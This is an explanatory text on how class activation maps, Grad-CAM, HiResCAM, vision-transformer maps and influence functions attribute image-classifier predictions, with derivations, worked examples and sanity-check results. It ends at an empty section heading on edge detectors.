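Coarse grids are a serious problem for small objects. In *SVD-Fusion CAM*, Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) tested CAM-based methods on a brain tumour classifier whose last grid had 8 by 8 cells. Pituitary tumours covered 0.9 of a cell on average. The classifier identified them almost without error, yet eight existing methods placed the map's brightest point inside the tumour in only 0.7% to 12.3% of cases. When Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues combined the last grid with an earlier one of 30 by 30 cells, their own method's rate rose from 7.3% to 27.7%. They estimate that an object should cover about four cells for the last grid alone to be enough.

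A cell also depends on much more than the block of pixels beneath it, so assigning its value to those pixels is an approximation, even though the sum over cells is exact. Each convolutional layer combines neighbouring values from the layer before, so the receptive field grows with depth. In the rebuilt VGGnet, it reaches 228 by 228 pixels at the last convolutional layer, which is larger than the whole photograph. Pixels near the centre of the receptive field usually have the most effect, so the maps are still useful for finding objects. But part of the value of a bright cell over a zebra's flank may come from the grass around the animal.

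The map also doesn't show which pattern the network found in a region. In *Visual Concept Recognition and Localization via Iterative Introspection*, Rosenfeld and Ullman (2016) compared the map for the correct class with the map for the highest-scoring wrong class on each photograph in a dataset of human actions. They drew a square window around the peak of each map, and the two windows overlapped by 0.64 on average. In a photograph of a violinist, the map for "shooting an arrow" highlighted the violin bow. The same region can therefore support two classes for different reasons, and a user who sees only the region has to guess those reasons.

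### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the need to rebuild the network. They replaced the output weight of each feature map with the average gradient of the class score over that map's cells:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{x,y} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial f_k(x,y)}, \qquad L_c(x,y) = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c f_k(x,y)\Big)$$

Here $Z$ is the number of cells in the map. In Zhou and colleagues' architecture, a small increase in any cell of feature map $k$ changes the score by $w_k^c$ times that increase. The gradients for that map therefore all equal $w_k^c$, and so does their average, which means Grad-CAM gives the same result as CAM with the negative cells set to zero. Other architectures may have no such weight, but their gradients can still be computed, so Grad-CAM can explain networks that end in several fully connected layers and networks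 that write captions or answer questions about images.

Grad-CAM's top-1 localisation error on an unmodified VGG-16 was 56.5%, against 57.2% for CAM on the rebuilt version. CAM had a slightly lower top-5 localisation error, at 45.1% against 46.4%. The unmodified network classified images more accurately, with a top-1 classification error of 30.4% against 33.4%.

Selvaraju and colleagues added the ReLU because negative cells often belong to other objects in the photograph. In a separate test, removing it raised the top-1 localisation error from 59.7% to 75.0%. The ReLU therefore helps locate objects, but it also discards the evidence against a class, which a full account of the score would include.

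Selvaraju and colleagues checked faithfulness by covering patches of each photograph and measuring how much the class score fell. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation between these falls and Grad-CAM's values was 0.254, where 1 would mean that both ranked the patches identically. CAM reached 0.208 and guided backpropagation 0.168. They concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful than the other two methods, but a correlation of 0.254 is weak, and its maps miss most of the ordering of patches by actual effect.

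Guided Grad-CAM recovers fine detail by multiplying Grad-CAM's map by the output of guided backpropagation. It can show the stripes on a cat, but it later failed randomisation tests that plain Grad-CAM passed.

### What the averaging hides

A fully connected layer can give each cell of a feature map its own weight. Suppose a network has one feature map, and its last layer has these weights:

$$f = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad w = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

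The top-left cell adds 6 to the score and the bottom-right cell subtracts 3, so the score is 3. Grad-CAM averages the four weights to get 0.25 and multiplies the whole feature map by that number, which gives both cells 0.75. The map therefore marks the bottom-right cell as evidence for the class, although that cell lowers the score. The two values also add up to 1.5 instead of 3.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified this problem and proposed to leave out the averaging. Their method, HiResCAM, multiplies each cell by its own gradient:

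$$H_c(x,y) = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial f_k(x,y)} \, f_k(x,y)$$

In the example, this gives 6 and −3, the actual contributions. Draelos and Carin prove that it gives the actual contributions for every convolutional network that ends in one fully connected layer, because the gradients there are the layer's weights. CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same map at the last convolutional layer, apart from scale and the ReLU, if the network ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, as the standard ResNets do.

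Draelos and Carin's proof covers the cells of the last feature maps. Each cell depends on a wide area of the photograph, so the proof is narrower than the guarantee they describe, which covers the locations that the model used. The proof also does not extend to networks with several fully connected layers, such as the VGG-16 in Selvaraju and colleagues' tests. HiResCAM applies gradient times input to feature maps instead of pixels, so saturation can again give important cells a gradient of zero if there are non-linear steps between the feature maps and the score.

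More generally, Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues treat Grad-CAM's averaged weights as an approximation to the full gradients, one that assumes each feature map matters equally everywhere. They prove that the best approximation using a single spatial pattern is always at least as close to the full gradients as Grad-CAM's, and strictly closer unless the best pattern is uniform, as it is directly before global average pooling.

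### Why finding the object is a poor test of faithfulness

A map that correctly marks an object's surroundings, such as the butterfly's leaf, scores badly on a test based on the object's location. Draelos and Carin therefore argue that researchers should never use overlap with the object to judge whether an explanation is correct.

Their experiments show that such a test can favor the less accurate method. They used two networks that end in one fully connected layer, for which HiResCAM gives each cell's exact contribution and Grad-CAM does not. Grad-CAM still overlapped the objects slightly better, averaging 31.8% against HiResCAM's 29.1% in one network and 29.4% against 28.9% in the other. Judging the maps by appearance would also have favored Grad-CAM, because crowd workers who compared 250 pairs of maps found Grad-CAM's larger and more focused on the object for most classes.

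The brain-tumour study contains a similar case. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues' method keeps only the strongest patterns in the gradients, the first of which accounts for 30% to 35% of their energy (the sum of their squares). HiResCAM keeps all of them, but when applied to the same layer it was worse at locating tumours. In the same study, Grad-CAM's brightest point fell inside 46.9% of meningiomas and only 9.4% of gliomas, although the two types cover similar numbers of cells. Gliomas have indistinct edges and cause swelling around them, so the classifier may be using signs outside the outline that doctors drew. If so, some of these misses are correct explanations, but the localisation score cannot separate them from real errors.

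The same caution applies to Zhou and colleagues' 37.1%. It shows that the regions that raise a class score usually lie on the object, which is a finding about the networks. We know that CAM divides the score correctly among the cells because the order of the sums can be exchanged, and this would be true even if every map missed its object.

### Maps for vision transformers

Many newer image classifiers are *vision transformers*, which have no convolutional feature maps. A vision transformer cuts the photograph into patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and represents each patch by a list of numbers called a token. In every layer, a step called *self-attention* lets each token take in information from all the others. An extra classification token collects information from the patches, and in the standard design only this token goes to the final classifier.

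Researchers who apply Grad-CAM to such a network must choose what to use in place of the feature maps. Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, examined 175 papers that had done this. Only 26 justified their version or cited earlier work as its basis, and 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks. For one standard transformer, Wall and colleagues count well over 100 plausible maps of the same prediction, depending on which layer, quantity and averaging method the researcher chooses. In their example photograph of a terrier, some maps highlighted the dog and others were almost the reverse.

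Maps from the last layer can be nearly blank. By then the classification token has already collected its information, so changing a patch's token no longer affects the score, and the gradient for that token is zero. Intermediate layers often give more convincing pictures, but choosing a layer for that reason favors maps that look plausible. Readers cannot reproduce a map if the paper reports only that it used Grad-CAM on a transformer.

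Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, instead changed the network, as Zhou and colleagues did. In their Hindered Transformer, patch tokens do not exchange information through self-attention. Each layer adds a weighted sum of processed patch tokens to the classification token, and nothing else changes it. The final classification token is therefore a sum with one term per patch and layer, plus constants that Jeanneret and colleagues divide equally among the patches. Applying the linear classifier to each term gives a map whose values add up to the class score.

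They call the loss of accuracy a reasonable trade-off. To limit the loss, the network merges neighbouring tokens in its deeper layers, and the map divides the credit for a merged token equally among its patches. The weights in each sum depend on all the patches, so covering one patch changes how much the others contribute. The map divides up the score the network gave, but does not predict the score it would give without a particular patch.

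## How do influence functions trace a prediction to training examples?

If a saliency map or class activation map shows that the "zebra" score depends on dry grass, the user may still want to know how the network came to rely on grass. To find out, researchers can use influence functions to trace the prediction back to the network's training photographs.

### Origins in robust statistics

The average of 1, 2, 3 and 10 is 4, larger than three of the four numbers, because the 10 pulls it up. Robust statistics is the study of how far a few unusual observations can pull a result. Frank Hampel measured this pull with a derivative in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (1974).

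If we mix a small share $\varepsilon$ of a new observation $x$ into data with mean $\mu$, the mean becomes $(1-\varepsilon)\mu + \varepsilon x$. The influence of $x$ is the rate at which the mean changes with $\varepsilon$, which is $x - \mu$. For a mean of 4, an observation of 10 has an influence of 6, and an observation of 1,000 has an influence of 996. An observation far above the middle has the same effect on the median however far away it is. According to *The Statistical Compass* (2026), a bounded influence function suggests that an estimate is robust to small contamination, while an unbounded one shows that it is sensitive to extreme observations.

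The idea has precursors in the 1940s, according to *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025). In *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression*, Cook and Weisberg (1980) applied it to least-squares regression, where the fitted line may reflect the peculiarities of a few cases more than the overall relationship. Analysts need to find those cases and decide whether to keep them. The paper's closing example used data from cloud-seeding experiments in Florida.

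Datasets in this early work were small. Koh and Liang mention an example with 24 observations and 10 parameters, for which a statistician could delete each observation in turn and refit the model. *Influential Instances*, a textbook chapter, calls this approach deletion diagnostics. The derivative becomes useful when refitting takes a lot of computation, as it does for a neural network. Koh and Liang took the formula for the derivative from *Residuals and Influence in Regression* (Cook and Weisberg, 1982).

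### From a change in weight to a change in loss

Let $z_1, \dots, z_n$ be the training examples, each consisting of an input and its label, and let $L(z, \theta)$ be the loss on example $z$ when the parameters are $\theta$. Training looks for the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss:

$$R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(z_i, \theta)$$

Removing an example is a jump, which calculus cannot handle directly. Koh and Liang therefore start with a small change that it can handle. They give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\varepsilon$, so that the best parameters become

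$$\hat\theta_{\varepsilon} = \arg\min_{\theta}\, \big\{ R(\theta) + \varepsilon L(z, \theta) \big\}$$

The slope is zero at a minimum, so the new parameters satisfy

$$0 = \nabla R(\hat\theta_{\varepsilon}) + \varepsilon \nabla L(z, \hat\theta_{\varepsilon})$$

where $\nabla$ stands for the gradient with respect to the parameters. This equation involves gradients at the unknown point $\hat\theta_\varepsilon$. A first-order Taylor expansion, which saliency maps use for the class score, expresses them through quantities at the known point $\hat\theta$. With $\Delta = \hat\theta_\varepsilon - \hat\theta$ for the change in parameters and $H$ for the Hessian of $R$ at $\hat\theta$, the expansion gives

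$$0 \approx \nabla R(\hat\theta) + \varepsilon \nabla L(z, \hat\theta) + \big[ H + \varepsilon \nabla^2 L(z, \hat\theta) \big] \Delta$$

Two terms now drop out. $\nabla R(\hat\theta)$ is zero because $\hat\theta$ minimises $R$. The product of $\varepsilon \nabla^2 L$ and $\Delta$ is negligible because $\Delta$ is itself roughly proportional to $\varepsilon$, which makes the product proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. Solving for $\Delta$ and dividing by $\varepsilon$ leaves

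$$\left.\frac{d\hat\theta_{\varepsilon}}{d\varepsilon}\right|_{\varepsilon = 0} = -H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

This extends the shift of $g/h$ from the bowl example to many parameters. The training example's gradient is the tilt, and multiplying by the inverse Hessian replaces dividing by the curvature.

Each example has a weight of $1/n$ in the average loss, so removing $z$ amounts to setting $\varepsilon = -1/n$. If the derivative stays the same all the way, the parameters change by

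$$\hat\theta_{-z} - \hat\theta \approx \frac{1}{n} H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

where $\hat\theta_{-z}$ is the result of training without $z$. The last step uses the chain rule. The change in loss on a test example is approximately the gradient of that loss multiplied by the change in parameters:

$$\mathcal{I}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z, \hat\theta)$$

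This number, the *influence score*, estimates how much the test loss would change if $z$ were removed. A positive score means the loss would rise, so the example helps the model on this test input. A negative score means the loss would fall, so the example harms it.

Koh and Liang's formula instead describes adding weight to a training example, so it has the opposite sign and no factor of $1/n$. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020) reverse the sign so that positive means supportive. But they calculate the loss for the label the model predicted rather than the correct one, so when the model is wrong, their supportive examples are the ones that made the mistake more likely.

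### A worked example

Suppose a model has one parameter, $\theta$, its training examples are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the loss on a number $z$ is $(\theta - z)^2/2$. The average loss is lowest when $\theta$ is the mean, 4. The gradient for each example is $\theta - z$ and the Hessian is 1.

The gradient for the example 10 is −6, so the formula predicts that removing it would shift $\theta$ by −6/4 = −1.5. The mean of the remaining examples, 1, 2 and 3, is 2, so the true shift is −2.

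Now take a test example at 1. Its loss is 4.5 and its gradient is 3, so the predicted change in its loss is 3 × (−1.5) = −4.5. The true loss after removal is 0.5, a change of −4. Repeating the calculation for every training example gives these results:

| Removed example | Predicted shift in $\theta$ | True shift | Influence score | True change in test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 2.25 | 3.5 |
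| 2 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.5 | 2.22 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 1.06 |
| 10 | −1.5 | −2 | −4.5 | −4 |

The scores rank the examples correctly and have the right signs, but their sizes are off because the formula underestimates every shift by a quarter and treats the test loss as a straight line when it is a curve. For the example 10, the two errors partly cancel. Multiplying the true shift of −2 by the slope of 3 would have given −6, which is further from the truth than the score of −4.5.

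The scores for every test example also add up to zero whenever training has reached a minimum, because the gradients of all the training examples then cancel out. Influence scores therefore do not divide the test loss of 4.5 among the training examples, and so lack the completeness property of Integrated Gradients.

The shifts are too small because the Hessian still includes the removed example. Removing the 10 leaves three examples to determine $\theta$, but the formula divides by the curvature of all four. A *Newton step* corrects this by using the curvature of the remaining examples, and for squared loss it gives the exact answer. But each removal then requires its own inverse Hessian, whereas influence functions use the same one for every example.

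*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) presents a correction that takes less computation, for models such as logistic regression. The correction divides the predicted shift by $1 - h$, where $h$ is the example's *leverage*, in this case its share of the total curvature. Each of the four numbers has a leverage of 1/4, so the predicted shift of −1.5 is divided by 3/4 and becomes −2. With 1,000 numbers, the leverage would be 1/1,000 and the correction would hardly matter. The uncorrected formula therefore works best when the training set is large compared with the number of parameters.

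### Changing an example instead of removing it

The same derivation also covers a training example with different contents. Koh and Liang move weight from the original $z$ to an altered version $z_\delta$. Moving all of it changes the parameters by approximately

$$-\frac{1}{n} H^{-1} \big( \nabla L(z_\delta, \hat\theta) - \nabla L(z, \hat\theta) \big)$$

If we replace 10 with 4 in the worked example, the gradient changes from −6 to 0 and the formula predicts a shift of −1.5. The mean does move from 4 to 2.5. The prediction is exact because there are still four examples, so the curvature has not changed.

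The alteration need not be small. It can be a different word in a sentence or a different label, because the formula moves weight gradually between two complete examples. When it is small and the input is continuous, such as the brightness of a pixel, one more derivative gives the effect of every feature of the training input at once:

$$-\frac{1}{n}\, \nabla L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_x \nabla_\theta L(z, \hat\theta)$$

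Here $\nabla_x \nabla_\theta L$ describes how the example's parameter gradient changes as each feature of its input $x$ changes. The result has one number per feature and, like a saliency map, shows which pixels of the training image would most affect the loss on the test image if slightly altered before training. The same calculation can reveal how vulnerable a model is to tampering with its training data.

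### What the derivation assumes

The derivation sets $\nabla R(\hat\theta)$ to zero, which is correct only if training has reached a minimum. It uses the Hessian, so the loss must be twice differentiable. It also assumes the loss is strictly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction and has a single lowest point. The Hessian then has an inverse, and retraining without an example reaches the minimum that the formula estimates.

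Neural networks usually break all three assumptions. Their training often stops early, ReLUs have a kink at zero, and the loss has many local minima. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) notes that the influence function of a deep network has no closed form, because the derivative must pass through the training process. Koh and Liang propose a remedy for each broken assumption.

If the loss curves downwards in some direction, the method adds a *damping* term $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction, replacing $H$ with $H + \lambda I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. With $\lambda = 0.01$, a curvature of −0.005 becomes 0.005, and the inverse exists. But damping also changes estimates that were already usable. It raises a curvature of 0.001 to 0.011, which makes the estimated shift in that direction eleven times smaller, but it barely changes a curvature of 10.

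If training stops before reaching a minimum, the remaining gradient would keep moving the parameters even with the training set unchanged. Koh and Liang show that, close to a minimum, a single Newton step is the sum of this movement and a second part that the influence function tracks. The movement is the same for every example, so it doesn't change their ranking.

When a loss has a kink, Koh and Liang calculate influence with a smoothed version of it. They tested this on a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier whose loss is zero for examples it gets right by a wide enough margin and otherwise rises in a straight line. A straight line has no curvature, so the Hessian doesn't reflect how close an example is to the kink, and the influence scores came out much too large. They then kept the trained SVM but replaced the kink with a tight curve in the influence calculation. With this change,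 the predictions for the 100 most influential training examples had a correlation of 0.95 with the results of retraining.

### Which training examples get high scores

Logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs a probability, shows what the formula rewards. Let the two labels be $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, and let the model give label $y$ the probability $\sigma(y\theta^{\top}x)$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1 + e^{-t})$. The influence score is then

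$$\mathcal{I}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = \frac{1}{n}\; y_{\text{test}}\, y \;\cdot\; \sigma(-y_{\text{test}}\theta^{\top}x_{\text{test}}) \;\cdot\; \sigma(-y\theta^{\top}x) \;\cdot\; x_{\text{test}}^{\top} H^{-1} x$$

The factor $\sigma(-y\theta^{\top}x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label for the training example. It is 0.01 for an example classified correctly with 99% confidence and 0.4 for one classified correctly with 60% confidence, so the second counts 40 times as much, other things being equal. Examples with a high loss, including outliers and mislabelled images, can dominate the parameters. The corresponding factor for the test example is the same for all training examples, so it does not affect their ranking.

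The last factor compares the two inputs, but through the inverse Hessian. Suppose images have only two pixels, which are usually bright together, and the Hessian is

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H^{-1} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 2.78 & -2.22 \\ -2.22 & 2.78 \end{pmatrix}$$

The curvature is 1.8 when the model's two weights rise together and 0.2 when one rises as the other falls. Raising both would change the model's output for nearly every training image, and so increase the loss on many of them. Opposite changes largely cancel out on images where both pixels are bright. A push of the same size therefore moves the weights nine times further when they move in opposite directions than when they move together. Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points to the removal of an example.

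A training image (1, 0) and a test image (0.5, 1) with the same label have an ordinary product $x_{\text{test}}^{\top} x$ of 0.5, because both have some brightness in the first pixel. With the inverse Hessian in between, the product is about −0.83, so the training image harms the prediction on the test image. Training on it makes the model rely more on the first pixel and less on the second, and the test prediction depends mainly on the second.

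A common way to explain a prediction by examples is to show its *nearest neighbours*, the training images most similar to the test image. If all image vectors have the same norm, these are the images with the largest $x_{\text{test}}^{\top} x$, so choosing them takes no account of the training loss or the Hessian. *Hessian-based toolbox for reliable and interpretable machine learning in physics* (2021) makes a similar point when it explains influence by two properties, the similarity of the removed example to the test example and how representative they are of the dataset.

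Koh and Liang left out these terms one at a time for a classifier of 1s and 7s from MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. Without the training-loss term, many examples with almost no influence got high scores. Without the Hessian, every training 7 seemed to help with a test 7 and every 1 seemed to harm it, because pixel values are never negative. According to the full formula, many of the harmful images were 7s. One of them was so different from the test image, as measured by the model, that training on it lowered the predicted probability that the test image was a 7.

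### Calculating the scores without the Hessian

With $n$ training examples and $p$ parameters, forming the Hessian and inverting it takes on the order of $np^2 + p^3$ operations. Koh and Liang avoid both steps. They first compute

$$s_{\text{test}} = H^{-1} \nabla L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta)$$

and then multiply this vector by the gradient of each training example. The difficult calculation thus happens once for each test example, and each training example needs only its gradient and a simple product.

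The method finds $s_{\text{test}}$ by multiplying the Hessian by vectors, which is much easier than writing the Hessian down. The *Hessian-vector product* $Hv$ is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction $v$. Software can calculate it by differentiating the gradient in that direction, which for one training example takes about as long as computing an ordinary gradient.

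*Conjugate gradients*, an older method for solving large systems of equations, turns the inversion into a search for a minimum. The vector $H^{-1}v$ is the value of $t$ that minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, t^{\top} H t - v^{\top} t$$

because the gradient of this expression, $Ht - v$, is zero when $Ht = v$. Each step of the search needs one Hessian-vector product over the whole training set. An exact solution takes $p$ steps, but far fewer usually give a good approximation.

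For large training sets, even one pass through all the data at every step is slow. The *stochastic estimate*, which later papers call LiSSA, looks at one random example per step. It starts with $v$ and repeats the update

$$u_j = v + (I - H_j)\, u_{j-1}$$

where $u_0 = v$ and $H_j$ is the Hessian of the loss on the example drawn at step $j$. If the curvature is always 0.5 and $v$ is 1, the values are 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, approaching 1/0.5 = 2. The updates approach the right answer only if no curvature is too large, so Koh and Liang scale the loss down where necessary. Small curvatures make the process slow. With a curvature of 0.01, it takes about 460 steps to get within 1% of the answer, although these flat directions are the ones in which an example can move the parameters furthest.

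Koh and Liang run $t$ steps, repeat the process $r$ times and average the results. Their digit classifier had 55,000 training examples and 7,840 parameters, and they used 5,000 steps and 10 repeats. If we ignore constant factors, the costs compare as follows:

| Calculation | Operations | For the digit classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Forming and inverting the Hessian | $np^2 + p^3$ | 3.9 trillion |
| Conjugate gradients, each step | $np$ | 0.43 billion |
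| Stochastic estimate, all steps and repeats | $rtp$ | 0.39 billion |
| Multiplying $s_{\text{test}}$ by every training gradient | $np$ | 0.43 billion |

The stochastic estimate used 50,000 draws, fewer than the number of training examples. Even a single repeat found the most influential examples, though with more noise.

Influence scores still take a long time to compute for larger models. Han and colleagues calculated them for BERT, a language model, after training only its last four layers and output layer on 10,000 examples. Each test input took about ten minutes on a graphics processor. At that rate, a training set of 1.2 million examples would take 20 hours per test input.

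The approximation also introduces errors. *Faithful and Fast Influence Function via Advanced Sampling* (2025) attributes inaccurate scores to random sampling, and *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) argues that a poor estimate of $H^{-1}v$ can make influence functions look less reliable than they are. A score that disagrees with retraining may therefore be due to an error in the calculation rather than a flaw in the formula.

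### Comparing the scores with retraining

Koh and Liang tested the formula on the digit classifier, a logistic regression model that meets its assumptions. They picked a test image that the model had misclassified and found the 500 training images with the largest scores, positive or negative. They then removed each image in turn, retrained the model and measured the change in the test loss. The predicted changes closely matched the actual ones, whether they were computed with conjugate gradients or with the stochastic estimate.

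Their harder test used a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, trained on a tenth of the digits. After 500,000 steps the network had still not reached a minimum, and its loss curved downwards in some directions, so they added damping of 0.01. For the 100 most influential training images, the predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.86.

That is a strong result for a network that breaks the assumptions, but the test was favourable. After removing an image, Koh and Liang continued training from the existing parameters for 30,000 steps instead of training a new network from scratch, which makes the network more likely to stay in the same valley of the loss. A correlation also does not measure whether the predicted changes have the right size. Later tests on deeper networks often found much weaker agreement.

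The predicted sizes of the effects can be wrong even for logistic regression. In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins removed groups of 0.1% to 5% of the training examples from several datasets, including the dog-and-fish photographs and the spam emails that Koh and Liang had used. The original formula typically underestimated the effects, as it underestimates the shifts in the mean example. Correcting for each example's leverage brought nearly all the predictions close to the results of retraining.

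The dog-and-fish classifier had 2,048 features and only 1,800 training images, so individual images could have high leverage. When Rubinstein and Hopkins used datasets with many more examples than features, or penalised large parameters strongly, the original formula was about as accurate as the corrected one. This fits the close match on Koh and Liang's digits, where the training images far outnumbered the parameters.

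Rubinstein and Hopkins also analysed logistic regression mathematically, for normally distributed random features. When one example is removed, the error scales roughly as $d/n^2$ for a Newton step and $d^{3/2}/n^2$ for the influence function, where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ is the number of training examples. Both errors shrink quickly as the training set grows, but additional features increase the influence function's error more.

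### What the scores revealed about trained models

Koh and Liang compared two classifiers of dogs and fish, each trained on 900 photographs per class. One was an SVM that compares images by pixel values, and the other was Inception v3, a deep network in which they trained only the last layer. Both correctly classified the same test photograph of a fish.

The training images that influenced the SVM were the ones closest to the test photograph in pixel values. Nearby fish images mostly helped the prediction and nearby dog images mostly harmed it, so the SVM behaved much like a nearest-neighbour method. For Inception, influence depended much less on pixel distance. Its two most helpful images shared the distinctive features of clownfish, while those for the SVM resembled the test photograph only superficially.

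Training images from either class could also help or harm Inception's prediction, and the logistic formula explains why some dogs were among the most helpful images for a test fish. For a dog and a fish, $y_{\text{test}}\,y$ is −1, so the dog helps whenever $x_{\text{test}}^{\top}H^{-1}x$ is also negative. Training on the dog leads the last layer to treat some feature as evidence for a dog, and the test fish has less of that feature than the rest of the data would suggest.

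These scores cover only the 1,800 photographs that trained the last layer. The classifier also needs features learned earlier from other photographs, which receive no scores.

In the second case, Koh and Liang introduced a known fault into the training data. They used logistic regression with 127 features to predict whether diabetic patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The data covered about 20,000 patients, including 24 children under ten, three of whom had been readmitted. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the 21 children who had not been readmitted, so three of the four children left in the training set were readmitted patients. The model then misclassified many of the children in the test set.

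The model's parameters did not reveal the cause, because 14 features had larger weights than the one that marked a patient as a child. Koh and Liang then calculated the training patients' influence scores for a randomly chosen child whom the model had misclassified. The four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. The child who had not been readmitted had a strongly positive score, and the other three had strongly negative ones. The derivative with respect to the training features showed that the "child" marker accounted for much of this influence.

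The method did so well here because almost no other patient's loss depends on the weight of the "child" marker. The curvature in that direction is therefore small, and each of the four children can move the weight a long way. A fault spread over thousands of ordinary patients would not produce scores that stand out like this. Koh and Liang leave open how to measure the effect of a whole group, such as all the patients from one hospital, because the formula relies on the model not changing much.

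Influence scores can also reveal labelling errors without a test set. Koh and Liang calculated the influence of each training example on its own loss, $\mathcal{I}(z, z)$, which estimates how much worse the model would do on the example without training on it. A mislabelled email typically has a high value, because the other emails suggest the opposite label.

"Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions" tested whether self-influence, an example's influence on the model's loss on that same example, helps find wrong labels. The experiment trained a spam filter on 4,147 emails after flipping a random 10% of the labels, then simulated a person checking emails in a given order and correcting the wrong labels. Checking the emails with the highest self-influence first repaired the data with fewer checks than starting with the highest training loss or checking in random order. In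 logistic regression, self-influence combines the model's error on an email with how unusual its words are, whereas a ranking by loss uses only the error. Because the flips were random, most of the affected emails were probably clear cases of spam or ordinary mail. People are more likely to mislabel ambiguous emails, whose wrong labels would be harder to detect.

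## Do saliency maps describe what the model has learned?

Koh and Liang could check a training example's influence score by retraining the model without it. Saliency maps can't be checked this directly, so researchers alter the network, its training labels or the photograph and see whether the map changes when it should and not otherwise.

### Randomising the weights

A network's weights store what it has learned in training, so a map that describes what the network learned should change if the weights are replaced with random numbers. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, using Inception v3 trained on ordinary photographs. They first randomised the top layer, which produces the class scores. They then worked down the network in 17 steps until no trained weights remained, and computed the maps again after each step.

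Gradient and Grad-CAM maps differed between the trained network and the random one. Guided backpropagation gave almost the same picture for both. Guided Grad-CAM, which takes its fine detail from guided backpropagation, hardly changed either. Someone using either guided method to look for a fault would have seen much the same map whether or not the network had learned anything.

The results for Integrated Gradients and gradient times input depended on how Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps. In the maps for a photograph of a junco, the bird's shape was still visible after they had randomised several blocks of layers. They also calculated the rank correlation between maps, which is about zero if the maps rank the pixels in unrelated orders. The correlation stayed high when they ignored the signs of the attributions, but when they kept the signs, it fell to about zero almost as soon as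 they had randomised the top layers.

A made-up strip of six pixels shows how both results can be true. The first two are black background with value 0, and the other four belong to a white digit with value 1.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Pixel 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient, trained network | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
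| Gradient, random network | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Gradient times input, trained network | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Gradient times input, random network | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Dropping the signs makes the last two rows identical, which raises their rank correlation from 0 to 1. Multiplying the gradients by the pixel values makes the digit visible in both maps, whatever the gradients are.

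In an earlier short paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), the same group had reported that random and trained networks produce similar explanations. Two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients replied in *A Note about* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018). They traced the result to ignoring the signs of the attributions and to counting pixels whose attribution is zero only because they match the baseline. When they corrected both, the Integrated Gradients maps of a random and a trained network were uncorrelated. Integrated Gradients therefore depends on the weights, but a viewer may not notice, especially if the display shows only absolute values.

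Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, confirmed the role of the multiplication by leaving it out. The Integrated Gradients maps for Inception looked random from the third randomised layer onwards without the factor $x_i - x_i'$, but not with it. The effect was specific to images. For the language model BERT, trained to judge whether a sentence is positive or negative, the explanations changed under randomisation whether or not the factor was included. BERT represents each word by a long list of numbers, and adding up the attributions over that list lets positive and negative values cancel. Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend looking at a map both with and without the factor, to see how much of its structure comes from the photograph.

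### Shuffling the labels

In their second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained the network until it gave more than 95% of those images their shuffled label. Such a network can only memorise the labels, and it does no better than chance on new images. If a saliency map for a CT scan looked the same whether the network was trained on real diagnoses or random ones, the map could not be explaining how scans relate to diagnoses.

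On handwritten digits, the maps from plain gradients and SmoothGrad changed substantially, and those from Grad-CAM became more disconnected. The maps from gradient times input and Integrated Gradients changed mainly in sign and still showed the digit clearly. Guided backpropagation's maps changed visibly, but for a 0 they still gave positive attributions to most of the digit. Adebayo and colleagues think an analyst could easily mistake some of these maps for explanations of a working classifier.

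### Why an edge detector can look like an explanation

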